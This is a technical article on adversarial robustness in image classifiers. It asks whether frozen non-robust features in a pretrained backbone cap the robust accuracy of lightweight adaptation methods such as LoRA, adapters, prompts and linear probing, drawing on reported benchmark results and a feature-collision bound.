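# Frozen non-robust features as a cap on the robust accuracy of lightweight adaptation

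## Background: adversarial robustness and the adaptation of frozen networks

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone slightly alters its inputs to make it fail. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, where changing each pixel by a few brightness levels, too little for a person to notice, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Engineers usually build such classifiers by taking a large network that another group has already trained on a general collection of images and adapting it to their own task. They can retrain all of its weights (full fine-tuning), or they can train a small number of added or selected parameters and freeze the rest (lightweight adaptation), which takes less computation. Lightweight adaptation does well on ordinary accuracy, but often less well on robustness when the original training used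 only unaltered images. A common explanation is that the frozen layers compute quantities that an attacker can easily change.

### Attacks, budgets and two kinds of accuracy

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, within an agreed limit, so that a classifier gives it the wrong label. Without a limit the problem would be meaningless, since an attacker could simply replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, therefore start by fixing a set of allowed perturbations. For images the usual set contains every perturbation δ that moves no pixel value by more than ε:

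‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The number ε is the perturbation budget. Pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every colour value of every pixel by up to eight steps, raising some and lowering others at the same time. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (Ngnawé, Heuillet et al., 2025) gives 4/255 and 8/255 as the common choices. The attacker usually knows everything about the network, including its weights.

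Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier f labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, ideally, the share that it labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget:

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

robust accuracy = P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε )

Nobody can check every δ for a large network, so researchers run attacks and report the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack they tried. This measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, and a stronger attack may lower it.

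The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It computes how the classifier's loss L changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step α in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back inside the budget (the operation Π below), and repeats:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign ∇ₓL(θ, x(t), y) )

The number in a label such as PGD-10 is the number of steps. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the attacks on each image ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that a network that withstands PGD would also withstand any other attack that relies only on gradients.

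PGD can overstate a classifier's robustness. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) traces its failures to the fixed step size and to the usual cross-entropy loss, whose gradient can shrink to zero when a classifier is very confident. The paper's replacement, AutoAttack, combines four attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the classifier's outputs. The others are FAB, which searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. An input counts as robust only if all four fail. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network from a reported 47.04% to 44.04%. Thirteen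 of the 49 deterministic models in the comparison lost more than ten points, and one fell from 31.4% to zero.

Misleading gradients have also inflated robust accuracy figures in lightweight adaptation. *ADAPT to Robustify Prompt Tuning Vision Transformers* (2024) examines existing defences applied to prompt tuning, which trains a few extra input vectors for a frozen network. Their robust accuracy dropped to about 1% under an attack designed for that setting, because ordinary attacks had been following misleading gradients. Robust accuracy figures are nearly useless for comparing methods unless the attack and its budget are also reported.

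### Adversarial fine-tuning with a frozen part

A pretrained classifier consists of a backbone, which turns an image into a vector of numbers, and a final classifier, which turns that vector into a label. A standard backbone is trained only on clean images, while a robust backbone is trained on attacked ones. Standard backbones are the usual case in practice because robust pretraining takes a lot of compute and nearly all widely used models in public repositories are non-robust, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out.

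The most successful way of gaining robustness is adversarial training, in which the training procedure attacks the current network at every step and then updates the weights on the attacked inputs. Adversarial fine-tuning applies this to a pretrained network. Hua, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning*, write it as a min-max problem with the parameters split in two. With θ for the frozen parameters and φ for the trainable ones, it reads:

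min over φ of E( max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ, φ) )

The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is the training. Under full fine-tuning, φ contains every weight and θ is empty. In all other cases, the attack exploits the whole network, including the frozen layers, while training can change only φ. Hua and colleagues usually train against a seven-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

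Some lightweight methods add no parameters and train only a chosen subset of the existing weights. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) expresses this restriction as a mask of zeros and ones that multiplies the gradient, so every weight whose mask entry is zero stays at its pretrained value.

If every setting of φ corresponds to some setting of the full weights, as it does when φ is a subset of them, the formula implies that the lowest possible adversarial loss under the restriction cannot be below the lowest possible under full fine-tuning. It does not give the size of the difference, which could be zero. In either case, training may end well above the lowest possible loss.

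### Robust and non-robust features

The vocabulary of the debate comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on clean data:

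E( y · f(x) ) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after the attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

E( min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label within the budget. In telling dogs from cats, for example, a feature that measures ear shape barely changes when every pixel value shifts by a few steps. Another feature might add up a faint, fine-grained pattern that is slightly more common in photographs of dogs. It could also predict the label well, but an attacker can erase the pattern or replace it with its opposite by changing each pixel value by a few steps.

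A feature can be both accurate and fragile. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues, 2025) uses a toy model, based on earlier work, in which each input contains d weak signals, each normally distributed with mean ηy and variance 1, where y is the label (+1 or −1). The average of the signals has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With 10,000 signals and η = 0.0233, the average has the correct sign 99% of the time. If an attacker shifts each signal by 2η against the label, which is less than a twentieth of the signal's standard deviation, the mean becomes −ηy and the average has the correct sign 1% of the time.

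Real image data seem to contain many such features. In their best-known experiment, Ilyas and colleagues slightly perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a standard classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labeled it as that class. Nearly all the new labels look wrong to a person. A fresh network trained on these images still classified 63.3% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, the new label depended on the old one, so the visible content of each image was consistently paired with a wrong class. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the perturbations must have carried information that holds for normal images.

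Ilyas and colleagues treat the activations of a classifier's second-to-last layer as its features. The definitions of robust and non-robust features also apply to units in the earlier layers of a frozen backbone, because each unit's output is a function of the input. But the definitions are relative to a task and a perturbation budget, so the same unit may be a non-robust feature for one set of labels and useless for another, or robust at 1/255 and not at 8/255.

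A non-robust feature can still be useful to a robust classifier. Suppose a is a robust signal, and b is uncorrelated with the label but easy for an attacker to change. Then a + b and a − b are both useful and non-robust, but their sum, 2a, is robust. Ilyas and colleagues concede that their formal definition admits such mixtures, but they argue that the mixtures cannot explain the relabelling results, because a network trained on perturbations of them would not generalise.

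Other work disputes how much this account explains. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that exploit non-robust features from what it calls adversarial bugs, which are blind spots of one particular set of weights. Ilyas and colleagues had already allowed that such bugs might exist. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are fully useful, arguing that if they were, a network should learn good representations from them alone. The dispute matters less for a frozen backbone, because freezing preserves blind spots as well as features. It still matters for the explanation's name, which attributes everything to features.

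### What the lightweight methods train

Most of the relevant experiments use vision transformers. These networks cut an image into patches, represent each patch as a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The common ViT-B model uses vectors with 768 entries and has about 86 million parameters.

Linear probing freezes the pretrained backbone and trains only a linear classifier on its outputs. For a ten-class task on ViT-B, this classifier has 7,690 parameters.

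Bias tuning trains the additive constants in each layer and the final classifier, and keeps the other weights frozen. *BitFit* (2021) introduced a version for the language model BERT, whose biases make up less than 0.1% of its parameters. Changing a bias shifts a layer's output by the same amount for every input, but the nonlinear steps that follow can make the effect vary between inputs.

Adapters are small two-layer networks placed inside each block. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019), an adapter compresses a vector of d entries to m entries, applies a nonlinearity, expands it back to d entries and adds it to the original vector. Each adapter has 2md + d + m parameters, or 99,136 for d = 768 and m = 64. At the start of training, it leaves the vector almost unchanged.

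LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds a trainable correction to a frozen weight matrix. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, replace the layer's output W₀x by:

h = W₀x + BAx

W₀ is a d by k matrix, B is d by r, and A is r by k. The rank r is chosen to be much smaller than d and k, and B starts at zero so that training begins from the pretrained network. A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 entries. At rank 16, B and A together have 24,576, or about 4% as many. The product BA can alter every entry of the matrix, but the change acts in at most 16 independent directions. Hu and colleagues, whose tasks involved no attacker, justified the restriction by hypothesizing that adaptation needs only low-rank changes. They found that a rank of one or two could be enough for the language model GPT-3.

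Visual prompts change the inputs to a network's layers but not the layers themselves. In *Visual Prompt Tuning*, Jia, Tang and colleagues (2022) place extra learned vectors beside the patch vectors, either before the first block only (shallow prompts) or before every block (deep prompts), and train them along with a linear classifier. Fifty deep prompts on ViT-B add 0.46 million parameters, about 0.5% of the network. *Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models* (2022) studies a different version, in which the prompt is a single learned pattern added to the pixels of every image.

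These restrictions reduce performance on clean data only slightly, if at all. Adapters came within 0.4 points of full fine-tuning on a standard collection of language tasks, and deep prompts beat full fine-tuning on 20 of 24 image tasks. Training few parameters is evidently not a major handicap in itself, so any shortfall that appears only under attack needs a more specific explanation.

### The argument for a cap

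The explanation that appeals to frozen non-robust features has four steps, and its pieces come from several papers.

1. *Standard pretraining fills the layers with non-robust features.* The support is the work of Ilyas and colleagues. A loss computed on clean data rewards any feature that correlates with the label and makes no distinction between robust and fragile ones. This is the best-supported step, though the evidence concerns the task on which the network was trained, and adaptation brings a new one.

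2. *Lightweight adaptation leaves those layers almost unchanged.* For the frozen weights this is true by construction. It is less obvious for what the layers compute. A correction with few parameters can still be large, and a frozen layer gives different outputs once a trained part before it has changed its inputs.

3. *Small trainable parts cannot undo the sensitivity.* Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FullLoRA*, compared a standard and an adversarially trained ViT-B and found especially marked differences in the layers that rescale the vectors before each attention and feed-forward part. They argue that ordinary LoRA on a frozen standard network struggles to approximate the adversarially trained weights, and that the earliest layers need adapting too. Wang and colleagues suspect that the low-rank constraint is misaligned with the directions robustness requires. Hua and colleagues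 conclude more broadly that lightweight adversarial fine-tuning cannot instil enough robustness in a non-robust model. Most of the argument's weight rests on this step, and the support for it is awkward. Yuan and colleagues go on to propose a lightweight method of their own, with about 5% of the trainable parameters, and report robust accuracy within one or two points of full fine-tuning.

4. *So robust accuracy is capped.* A cap is a number that robust accuracy cannot exceed for any setting of φ while θ stays fixed, and it explains the shortfall only if it lies below what full fine-tuning achieves. This is a much stronger claim than that lightweight methods have scored lower so far. One setting of φ with a higher robust accuracy, under an attack strong enough to trust, would refute a proposed cap, while a long series of disappointing training runs would not establish one.

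## The robust accuracy lost when a standard backbone is frozen

Freezing most of a standard backbone's weights during adversarial fine-tuning usually lowers its robust accuracy, sometimes by more than half. Calling the lower figure a cap can mean three things. The frozen layers may rule out anything better (a true cap). A better setting of the trainable parameters may exist, but training may not reach it (a training failure). Or training may find a setting that withstands attacks on the training images but not on new ones (a generalisation failure).

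### Telling the three apart

Let C be the highest robust accuracy on new images that any setting of the trainable parameters can reach. If full fine-tuning ends at R_full and lightweight adaptation at R_light, the shortfall is:

R_full − R_light = (R_full − C) + (C − R_light)

If R_full − C is positive, it is the loss that the frozen weights make unavoidable. C − R_light includes the loss from training and generalisation failures, and it cannot be negative. Experiments measure only the sum of these two terms, R_full − R_light, because nobody knows C.

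Generalisation failures are the easiest to recognise. Robust accuracy is much higher on the training images than on the test images, and more labelled images should narrow the difference even if the same parameters are trainable. In a training failure, robust accuracy is low even on the training images, but a different learning rate, starting point, loss or training length raises it. If there is a cap, none of these changes will raise robust accuracy above C, and only unfreezing weights or adding another kind of trainable part will. Failed runs cannot establish a cap, so proving one takes a mathematical argument that covers every setting.

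A single frozen backbone with high robust accuracy would refute the cap, but the result reported for a diffusion model, which learns to generate images by removing noise, may overstate its robustness. Yagoda and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a frozen diffusion model and reported 46.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Their network adds random noise as it classifies, which can mislead an attack that relies on single gradients. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that a simple attack that averages over the noise could reduce the figure to 17.3%. It also tested a linear probe with the noise held fixed, and concluded that diffusion features still need robust training to be competitive.

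### Six methods on standard and robust backbones

The most direct measurements come from Hua and colleagues (2024), who adversarially fine-tuned ViT-B and Swin-B (a transformer that computes attention within small windows of the image) using full fine-tuning and five lightweight methods. Each network started from either a standard backbone, pretrained on clean images from ImageNet-1k (about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes), or a robust one, pretrained on the same images under a three-step PGD attack with a budget of 4/255. For ViT-B they also tried CLIP, a standard backbone trained on roughly two billion image-caption pairs.

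Their LoRA had rank 16 and changed only two matrices in each attention layer. On ViT-B, it has about 0.6 million trainable parameters, compared with 1.8 million for their adapters, which compress 768 dimensions to 96. They also trained the final classifier with every method. They chose learning rates by grid search and kept the epoch that performed best on validation images.

The table gives their robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-10 with a budget of 8/255, in per cent, with clean accuracy in brackets.

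| Method | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, CLIP | ViT-B, robust | Swin-B, standard | Swin-B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.45 (87.91) | 45.26 (78.53) | 51.62 (89.32) | 51.79 (87.54) | 59.12 (93.02) |
| Adapters | 29.13 (64.19) | 28.51 (58.70) | 52.63 (88.17) | 32.83 (70.32) | 55.70 (90.23) |
| LoRA | 47.68 (82.42) | 41.01 (69.43) | 56.28 (90.03) | 47.67 (80.55) | 56.88 (90.02) |
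| Bias tuning | 31.19 (56.30) | 32.06 (55.85) | 52.94 (88.29) | 35.02 (62.25) | 56.94 (90.25) |
| Deep prompts | 31.40 (68.61) | 24.87 (40.43) | 54.25 (88.64) | 35.12 (66.90) | 57.38 (90.24) |
| Linear probing | 0.21 (52.99) | 0.00 (74.88) | 35.81 (84.42) | 1.62 (42.13) | 37.30 (84.16) |

Adapters reach only 29.13% robust accuracy on a standard ViT-B, but adapters of the same size on the same task reach 52.63% on a robust ViT-B, a gain of 23.50 points. The adapters therefore have enough parameters for the task, and adversarial training works with them, when the frozen layers are robust. Full fine-tuning gains only 1.17 points from the same change, so the choice of backbone matters far more when most of it stays frozen.

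This interaction between backbone and method is the main evidence that frozen features cause the loss in robust accuracy. It also appears on Swin-B, where adapters gain 22.87 points and full fine-tuning gains 7.33. Bias tuning and prompts gain between 21 and 23 points on both networks.

Training failures could also produce this interaction. A robust backbone leaves the trainable parts with less to do, which may make a good setting easier to find, not just possible. The two backbones also differ in more than the robustness of their features, since different groups trained them with different recipes. Hua and colleagues list one best learning rate for each method and dataset in their supplement, with no separate values for the standard backbones. The comparison includes only test accuracy, so it cannot distinguish training failures from generalisation failures.

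CLIP's much larger pretraining set did not make up for the lack of robust pretraining. Its ViT-B had lower robust accuracy than the ImageNet-pretrained ViT-B under full fine-tuning, adapters, LoRA and prompts, and was only slightly ahead with bias tuning. Linear probing on CLIP classified 74.88% of the clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and none of the attacked ones, which shows particularly clearly that features can be useful but not robust.

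### LoRA's near-success and its collapse

LoRA fits this explanation less well. Starting from the standard ViT-B, it reached 47.68% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, only 2.77 points below full fine-tuning, with a third as many trainable parameters as the adapters. Nearly all of the frozen weights were the same for both methods, so those weights alone cannot impose a cap near 30%.

Adapters might still have their own cap, because C depends on the form of the trainable part as well as on the frozen weights. LoRA changes the attention computation directly, while these adapters act only after each feed-forward part. But a claim about lightweight adaptation in general has to hold for the best lightweight method, which lost little robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

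*Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models* (2024) reports similar scores of 47.25% to 48.63%, depending on the attack, for LoRA with ordinary adversarial training on ViT-B and CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning scored 0.84 to 2.28 points more, though with a different loss. This version of LoRA trained 9.36 million parameters, about sixteen times as many as the version Hua and colleagues used. The paper's own method, which generates LoRA corrections for several losses and merges them, scored 50.29% to 53.93% and beat full fine-tuning with either of two single losses under every attack. In 2026, Wang and colleagues still found ordinary LoRA 2.83 points behind a method that trains a selected 3.6% of ViT-B's own weights.

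The same LoRA set-up failed completely on Caltech256, which has 257 classes. Hua and colleagues trained on 57 images per class, compared with 5,000 for CIFAR-10. The next table shows the results under the same attack and in the same layout as the first.

| Method | ViT-B, standard | ViT-B, CLIP | ViT-B, robust | Swin-B, standard | Swin-B, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 25.91 (52.82) | 5.29 (37.16) | 36.68 (71.01) | 34.77 (62.71) | 49.13 (77.35) |
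| Adapters | 10.94 (46.24) | 6.60 (7.95) | 46.51 (78.11) | 10.27 (41.48) | 52.73 (80.24) |
| LoRA | 1.07 (1.01) | 4.86 (4.86) | 45.16 (75.22) | 0.28 (0.29) | 50.25 (77.02) |
| Bias tuning | 16.07 (41.07) | 4.95 (8.59) | 47.19 (77.09) | 1.44 (1.44) | 52.43 (79.50) |
| Deep prompts | 9.89 (36.94) | 4.86 (7.70) | 46.79 (75.54) | 18.36 (45.22) | 53.07 (79.74) |
| Linear probing | 0.50 (53.80) | 0.54 (26.06) | 48.22 (79.35) | 0.60 (25.92) | 54.47 (81.79) |

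Starting from the standard backbones, LoRA scored about 1% with ViT-B and 0.3% with Swin-B on both clean and attacked images. Guessing would give 0.39%. Non-robust features cannot account for this, because by definition they remain useful on clean images. Linear probing on the same frozen ViT-B classified 53.80% of clean images correctly. Linear probing is equivalent to LoRA with the correction BA set to zero, so LoRA could have reached the same accuracy.

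That setting was hardly robust, and adversarial training does not optimize for clean accuracy. A network that gives nearly the same uncertain answer for every image can have a lower loss on attacked images than one that is accurate but easily fooled, so training that makes no early progress can end up producing such answers. The equal clean and robust scores are consistent with this explanation. Bias tuning collapsed in the same way on Swin-B, scoring 1.44%, but reached 16.07% on ViT-B.

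Better training might have prevented the collapse. For LoRA from a random classifier, Hua and colleagues list 0.001 as the best base learning rate on Caltech256, but that was the lowest they tried, so a lower one may have worked better. They also attacked at the full budget from the first epoch, a practice that Ngnawé and colleagues propose replacing with a schedule. Neither point proves that LoRA could have become robust on this task, but a run that lost even its clean accuracy gives very little evidence about the value of C.

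Full fine-tuning also has a large shortfall on Caltech256. Starting from the standard ViT-B, it reached 25.91% robust accuracy, 22 points below the 48.22% reached by a robust ViT-B with only a new linear classifier. On Swin-B the difference was 20 points. Frozen features cannot be the cause, because full fine-tuning freezes nothing and the standard and robust backbones share an architecture, so it could in principle have arrived at the robust model's weights. The likelier causes are training and the small dataset, since the robust backbone had been trained against attacks on far more images than Caltech256 contains. If these problems lowered full fine-tuning's accuracy by 20 points, they could well account for part of the lightweight methods' losses too.

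### What an adapted network inherits

Hua and colleagues also tested more directly whether the frozen layers carry robustness. They fine-tuned robust backbones on clean images only, so any remaining robustness had to come from pretraining. On Caltech256, linear probing kept a robust accuracy of 32.72% on ViT-B and 47.10% on Swin-B, while full fine-tuning, which could overwrite the robust features, kept 6.41% and 0.16%. With standard backbones, linear probing reached only 0.50% and 0.60% even with adversarial training, so the robust accuracy of a linear classifier on frozen features depends almost entirely on pretraining.

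The other lightweight methods preserved less robustness. After clean fine-tuning on Caltech256, adapters, LoRA, bias tuning and prompts on ViT-B kept between 4% and 10% robust accuracy, although they left most weights frozen. Small trainable parts can evidently undo most of a backbone's robustness. This does not show that they can make a non-robust backbone robust to the same degree, because robustness may be much easier to destroy than to add.

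Networks fine-tuned from standard ImageNet pretraining also inherit its non-robust features. This inheritance is not evidence of a cap when the fine-tuning uses only clean images, because clean images do not penalise fragile features. The relevant test is whether non-robust features remain after adversarial fine-tuning, and Hua and colleagues offer a small piece of visual evidence on this. They plotted how strongly each pixel affects the loss for some Caltech256 images. The plots followed the shapes in the image when the backbone was robust. They did so noticeably less when a standard backbone was adapted with any of the lightweight methods, while full fine-tuning restored some of the structure.

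The robustness that a linear probe inherits from a frozen backbone depends on the attack budget. Hua and colleagues tested a robust Swin-B on Stanford Dogs, a dataset of 120 dog breeds, using AutoAttack. At 4/255, the budget used in pretraining, linear probing reached 73.5% robust accuracy and beat every other method that started from a random classifier. At 8/255 it reached 30.9%, behind adapters (36.3%), bias tuning (35.9%), prompts (34.4%) and LoRA (32.4%). This is as one would expect if frozen features limit a linear classifier, since methods that can alter the features do better once the attack exceeds the budget the features were trained for.

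Linear probing also depends on how well the backbone's features suit the new task. With robust backbones, it gave the highest robust accuracy of the six methods on Caltech256 and the lowest on CIFAR-10. Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning across five datasets and 51 trained models. Where linear probing did relatively well on clean data, its adversarial version did relatively well under attack, with a correlation of 0.896. The correlation rests on fewer independent observations than there are points in the plot, because they paired every full fine-tuning run on a dataset with every linear probing run. For CIFAR-10, five runs of one method and six of the other gave 30 points.

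These results led to a two-stage method called robust linear initialisation. The first stage freezes a robust backbone and trains only the final classifier on attacked images. The second stage starts adversarial fine-tuning from that classifier instead of a random one. On a robust Swin-B, averaged over four methods and five datasets, this raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy under PGD-10 by 2.44 points. Under AutoAttack, the average gain was 3.53 points.

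The gain was much larger than average on Stanford Dogs, where the robust accuracy of full fine-tuning rose from 24.79% to 45.57%. The network, the data and the set of trainable weights had not changed, so a true cap could not have caused the 20.78-point shortfall. Most of the gain seems to come from fine-tuning doing less damage. The first-stage classifier already reached 45.45% without further training, and its clean accuracy of 91.55% exactly matched that of the fully fine-tuned network.

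Overfitting may explain part of the original loss of robust accuracy. When the classifier was initialised randomly, the validation loss of adversarial adapters on Stanford Dogs rose during training, but with robust linear initialisation it kept falling. Training few parameters therefore does not guarantee good generalisation under attack. All of these gains come from robust backbones. Hua and colleagues did not try the method on standard ones, where linear probing would provide almost no robustness to start from.

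### Forty backbones and three training regimes

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) covers many more backbones, though linear probing is the only lightweight method in it. It combines 40 backbones, five of them robust, with two adversarial losses on six small datasets. The losses are ordinary adversarial training and TRADES, which adds a penalty when the network's predictions differ between a clean image and its attacked version. The study trains each combination with linear probing for 50 epochs and with full fine-tuning for either five or 50 epochs, all with a training budget of 4/255.

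The study's overall score is the sum of its accuracies, each from 0 to 1, on the six datasets under five conditions, so the maximum is 30. Three of the conditions use AutoAttack, each with a different measure of perturbation size. The other two use clean images and images with common corruptions such as blur. Together these two contribute up to 12 points, so a network can score fairly well without resisting any attack.

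The table gives the best score for each type of pretraining.

| Pretraining | Linear probing, 50 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 5 epochs | Full fine-tuning, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images, one stage | 7.1 | 6.4 | 19.8 |
| Labelled images, several stages | 8.0 | 7.3 | 18.7 |
| Unlabelled images | 8.1 | 5.7 | 17.6 |
| Images with captions | 7.5 | 5.6 | 19.4 |
| Captions, then labelled images | 6.9 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
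| Robust (attacked labelled images) | 9.1 | 7.7 | 16.6 |

Robust backbones scored best under linear probing and short full fine-tuning, but not after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning. This agrees with the interaction Hua and colleagues found. However, their poor results with CLIP do not carry over to every network. ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network pretrained on images with captions, scored 19.4 (last column), the second-highest result in the study.

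Five architectures appear in both a robust version and a standard one pretrained on the same ImageNet-1k images. Comparing these pairs is fairer than comparing the best score of each type, because types with more backbones have more chances to do well. On average over the five architectures and both losses, robust pretraining raises the linear probing score from 3.3 to 5.1. It makes almost no difference to full fine-tuning, with 3.8 against 3.7 after five epochs and 11.9 against 11.6 after 50.

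The robust backbones' advantage under linear probing comes from the three medium-sized networks. For the two large ones, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B, the robust version scored lower than the standard version with both losses. With TRADES, ViT-B scored 1.7 from the robust backbone and 4.3 from the standard one, whereas in Hua and colleagues' experiments the robust ViT-B was far ahead of the standard one. The two studies used different robust backbones and datasets, and the extra points for clean images in the 2025 study may favour standard features. That study also allowed 140 minutes for choosing the training settings of each combination, so fewer settings could be tried for large networks.

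The study also ranks the combinations by how many others they beat on each dataset and condition. Robust backbones take the first eight places under linear probing, but after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning the best of them is ninth. A combination can rank high under linear probing and still have very low accuracy. Ninth place in the linear probing ranking goes to a standard EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network, with a total score of 0.98, or an average accuracy of about 3%.

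Full fine-tuning for five epochs helps test the idea of a cap because it freezes nothing. Its best score was 7.7, lower than the 9.1 for linear probing. The study's most successful backbone, a standard ConvNeXt-B trained with TRADES, scored 19.8 after 50 epochs of full fine-tuning, about 7.1 with linear probing and 5.8 after five epochs of full fine-tuning. Stopping early therefore lowered this network's score slightly more than freezing its entire backbone did, so the size of a loss does not reliably show whether frozen features caused it.

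## Feature collisions: the exact limit on anything placed after a frozen layer

A short proof can establish a cap when every trainable part comes after the frozen layers, as in linear probing. Write g for the frozen layers and h for the head, meaning everything after them, so that the network's answer to an input x is h(g(x)). Let u and v be two test images of different classes. Suppose an attacker can perturb each of them within the budget so that the frozen layers give the same output:

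g(u + δ) = g(v + δ′), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ‖δ′‖∞ ≤ ε

This is a feature collision. The head receives the same vector for both images, so it gives them the same label, which must be wrong for at least one of them. So no head can classify both u and v robustly. The proof holds for any h, whether it is a single linear layer or a network larger than the backbone, and regardless of how it is trained or on how much data.

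### From colliding pairs to a limit on robust accuracy

To turn collisions into a limit, draw a point for each test image and a line between any two images of different classes that collide. A matching is a set of lines with no endpoints in common. Each line in a matching costs the head at least one error, and these errors all fall on different images because no image belongs to two of the lines. If there are n images and a matching of m lines, then:

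robust error ≥ m/n, so robust accuracy ≤ 1 − m/n

For example, suppose a test set has 500 cats and 500 dogs, and 200 of the cats each collide with a different dog. No head can exceed 80% robust accuracy on this test set, because each of the 200 pairs forces at least one error. This limit would not apply if all 200 cats collided with the same dog, because a head could misclassify that dog and still classify every cat correctly.

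With two classes, the largest matching gives the exact limit. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved a general version for classifiers that see the raw input in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and noted that for finite sets it is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem of graph theory. By that theorem, if the largest matching has m lines, removing some set of m images leaves no collisions among the rest. A head that assigns "cat" to every output an attacker can reach from one of the remaining cats, and "dog" to everything else, then classifies all n − m remaining images robustly. Such a head may be extremely complicated, and its construction uses the test labels, so a trained head may do much worse.

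With more than two classes, the bound remains valid but may overstate the achievable accuracy. If three images from three different classes all collide with one another, the largest matching has one line and so guarantees only one error, but a head that gives one definite label per output must get at least two of the images wrong. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification*, extended the theory to groups of three or more images that an attacker can perturb to a common point. For the raw CIFAR-10 training images, with perturbations of Euclidean length up to 3, they found about 3 million such triples and 10 million groups of four. Including these groups did not change the bound they had computed from pairs alone.

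### Collisions in the raw images

Some collisions would occur even without frozen layers. If no pixel value differs by more than 2ε between u and v, an attacker can turn both into the same image, and no classifier can get both right. Bhagoji and colleagues checked how often this happens among 2,000 cat and 2,000 horse images from the CIFAR-10 training set. They found no unavoidable errors until the per-pixel budget reached about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. At 8/255, any collision between these images would therefore have to come from the frozen layers.

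Robust accuracy can be low even without collisions. Dai and colleagues used TRADES to train a network on CIFAR-10 planes, birds and ships, with every weight trainable. Its error under attack stayed at about 60% or higher, compared with 67% for random guessing. This was true even at an attack budget for which the best possible classifier would have made almost no errors on the same images. Collisions in the data cannot explain this large gap, whether it came from the architecture or the training.

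### Why sensitive features can still carry robust information

The frozen-feature explanation tends to conflate how easily an attacker can change a layer's outputs with whether the class can still be recovered from them. A small example separates the two. Suppose each input has coordinates (x1, x2), equal to (+1, +0.1) for the positive class and (−1, −0.1) for the negative class, and the attacker may change each coordinate by up to 0.2. Then x1 is a robust feature because the attacker cannot flip its sign, but x2 is not, because subtracting 0.2 turns +0.1 into −0.1.

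The table shows the values that several quantities take on clean inputs and the ranges that an attacker can reach.

| Quantity | Positive, clean | Positive, attacked | Negative, clean | Negative, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 1 | 0.8 to 1.2 | −1 | −1.2 to −0.8 |
| a = x1 + 10·x2 | 2 | −0.2 to 4.2 | −2 | −4.2 to 0.2 |
| b = x1 − 10·x2 | 0 | −2.2 to 2.2 | 0 | −2.2 to 2.2 |
| a + b = 2·x1 | 2 | 1.6 to 2.4 | −2 | −2.4 to −1.6 |

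Suppose first that the frozen layer computes only a. On clean inputs a is 2 or −2, so any sensible head is perfectly accurate. Under attack the two ranges overlap, since changing the positive input to (1, −0.1) and the negative one to (−1, 0.1) gives a = 0 in both cases. If the classes are equally common, no head can exceed 50% robust accuracy. The frozen layer is the only cause of this cap, because a classifier with access to x1 would reach 100%.

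Now suppose the frozen layer computes both a and b. An attacker can still move each output by up to 2.2, but a head that adds the outputs cancels the fragile coordinate, recovers 2·x1 and is correct under every allowed attack. This removes the cap even though the layer is just as sensitive.

The second output, b, is zero for both classes on clean data and swings widely under attack, so anyone who judged the features one at a time would discard it. If a linear head starts from zero weights and trains only on clean inputs, the gradient for b's weight is always zero, so that weight stays at zero. The head then depends entirely on a, and an attacker can defeat it. Adversarial training of the same head gives a and b equal weights, which makes the classifier robust. A frozen layer full of sensitive features can therefore support a robust head, provided that cancelling the sensitivity lowers the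 training loss.

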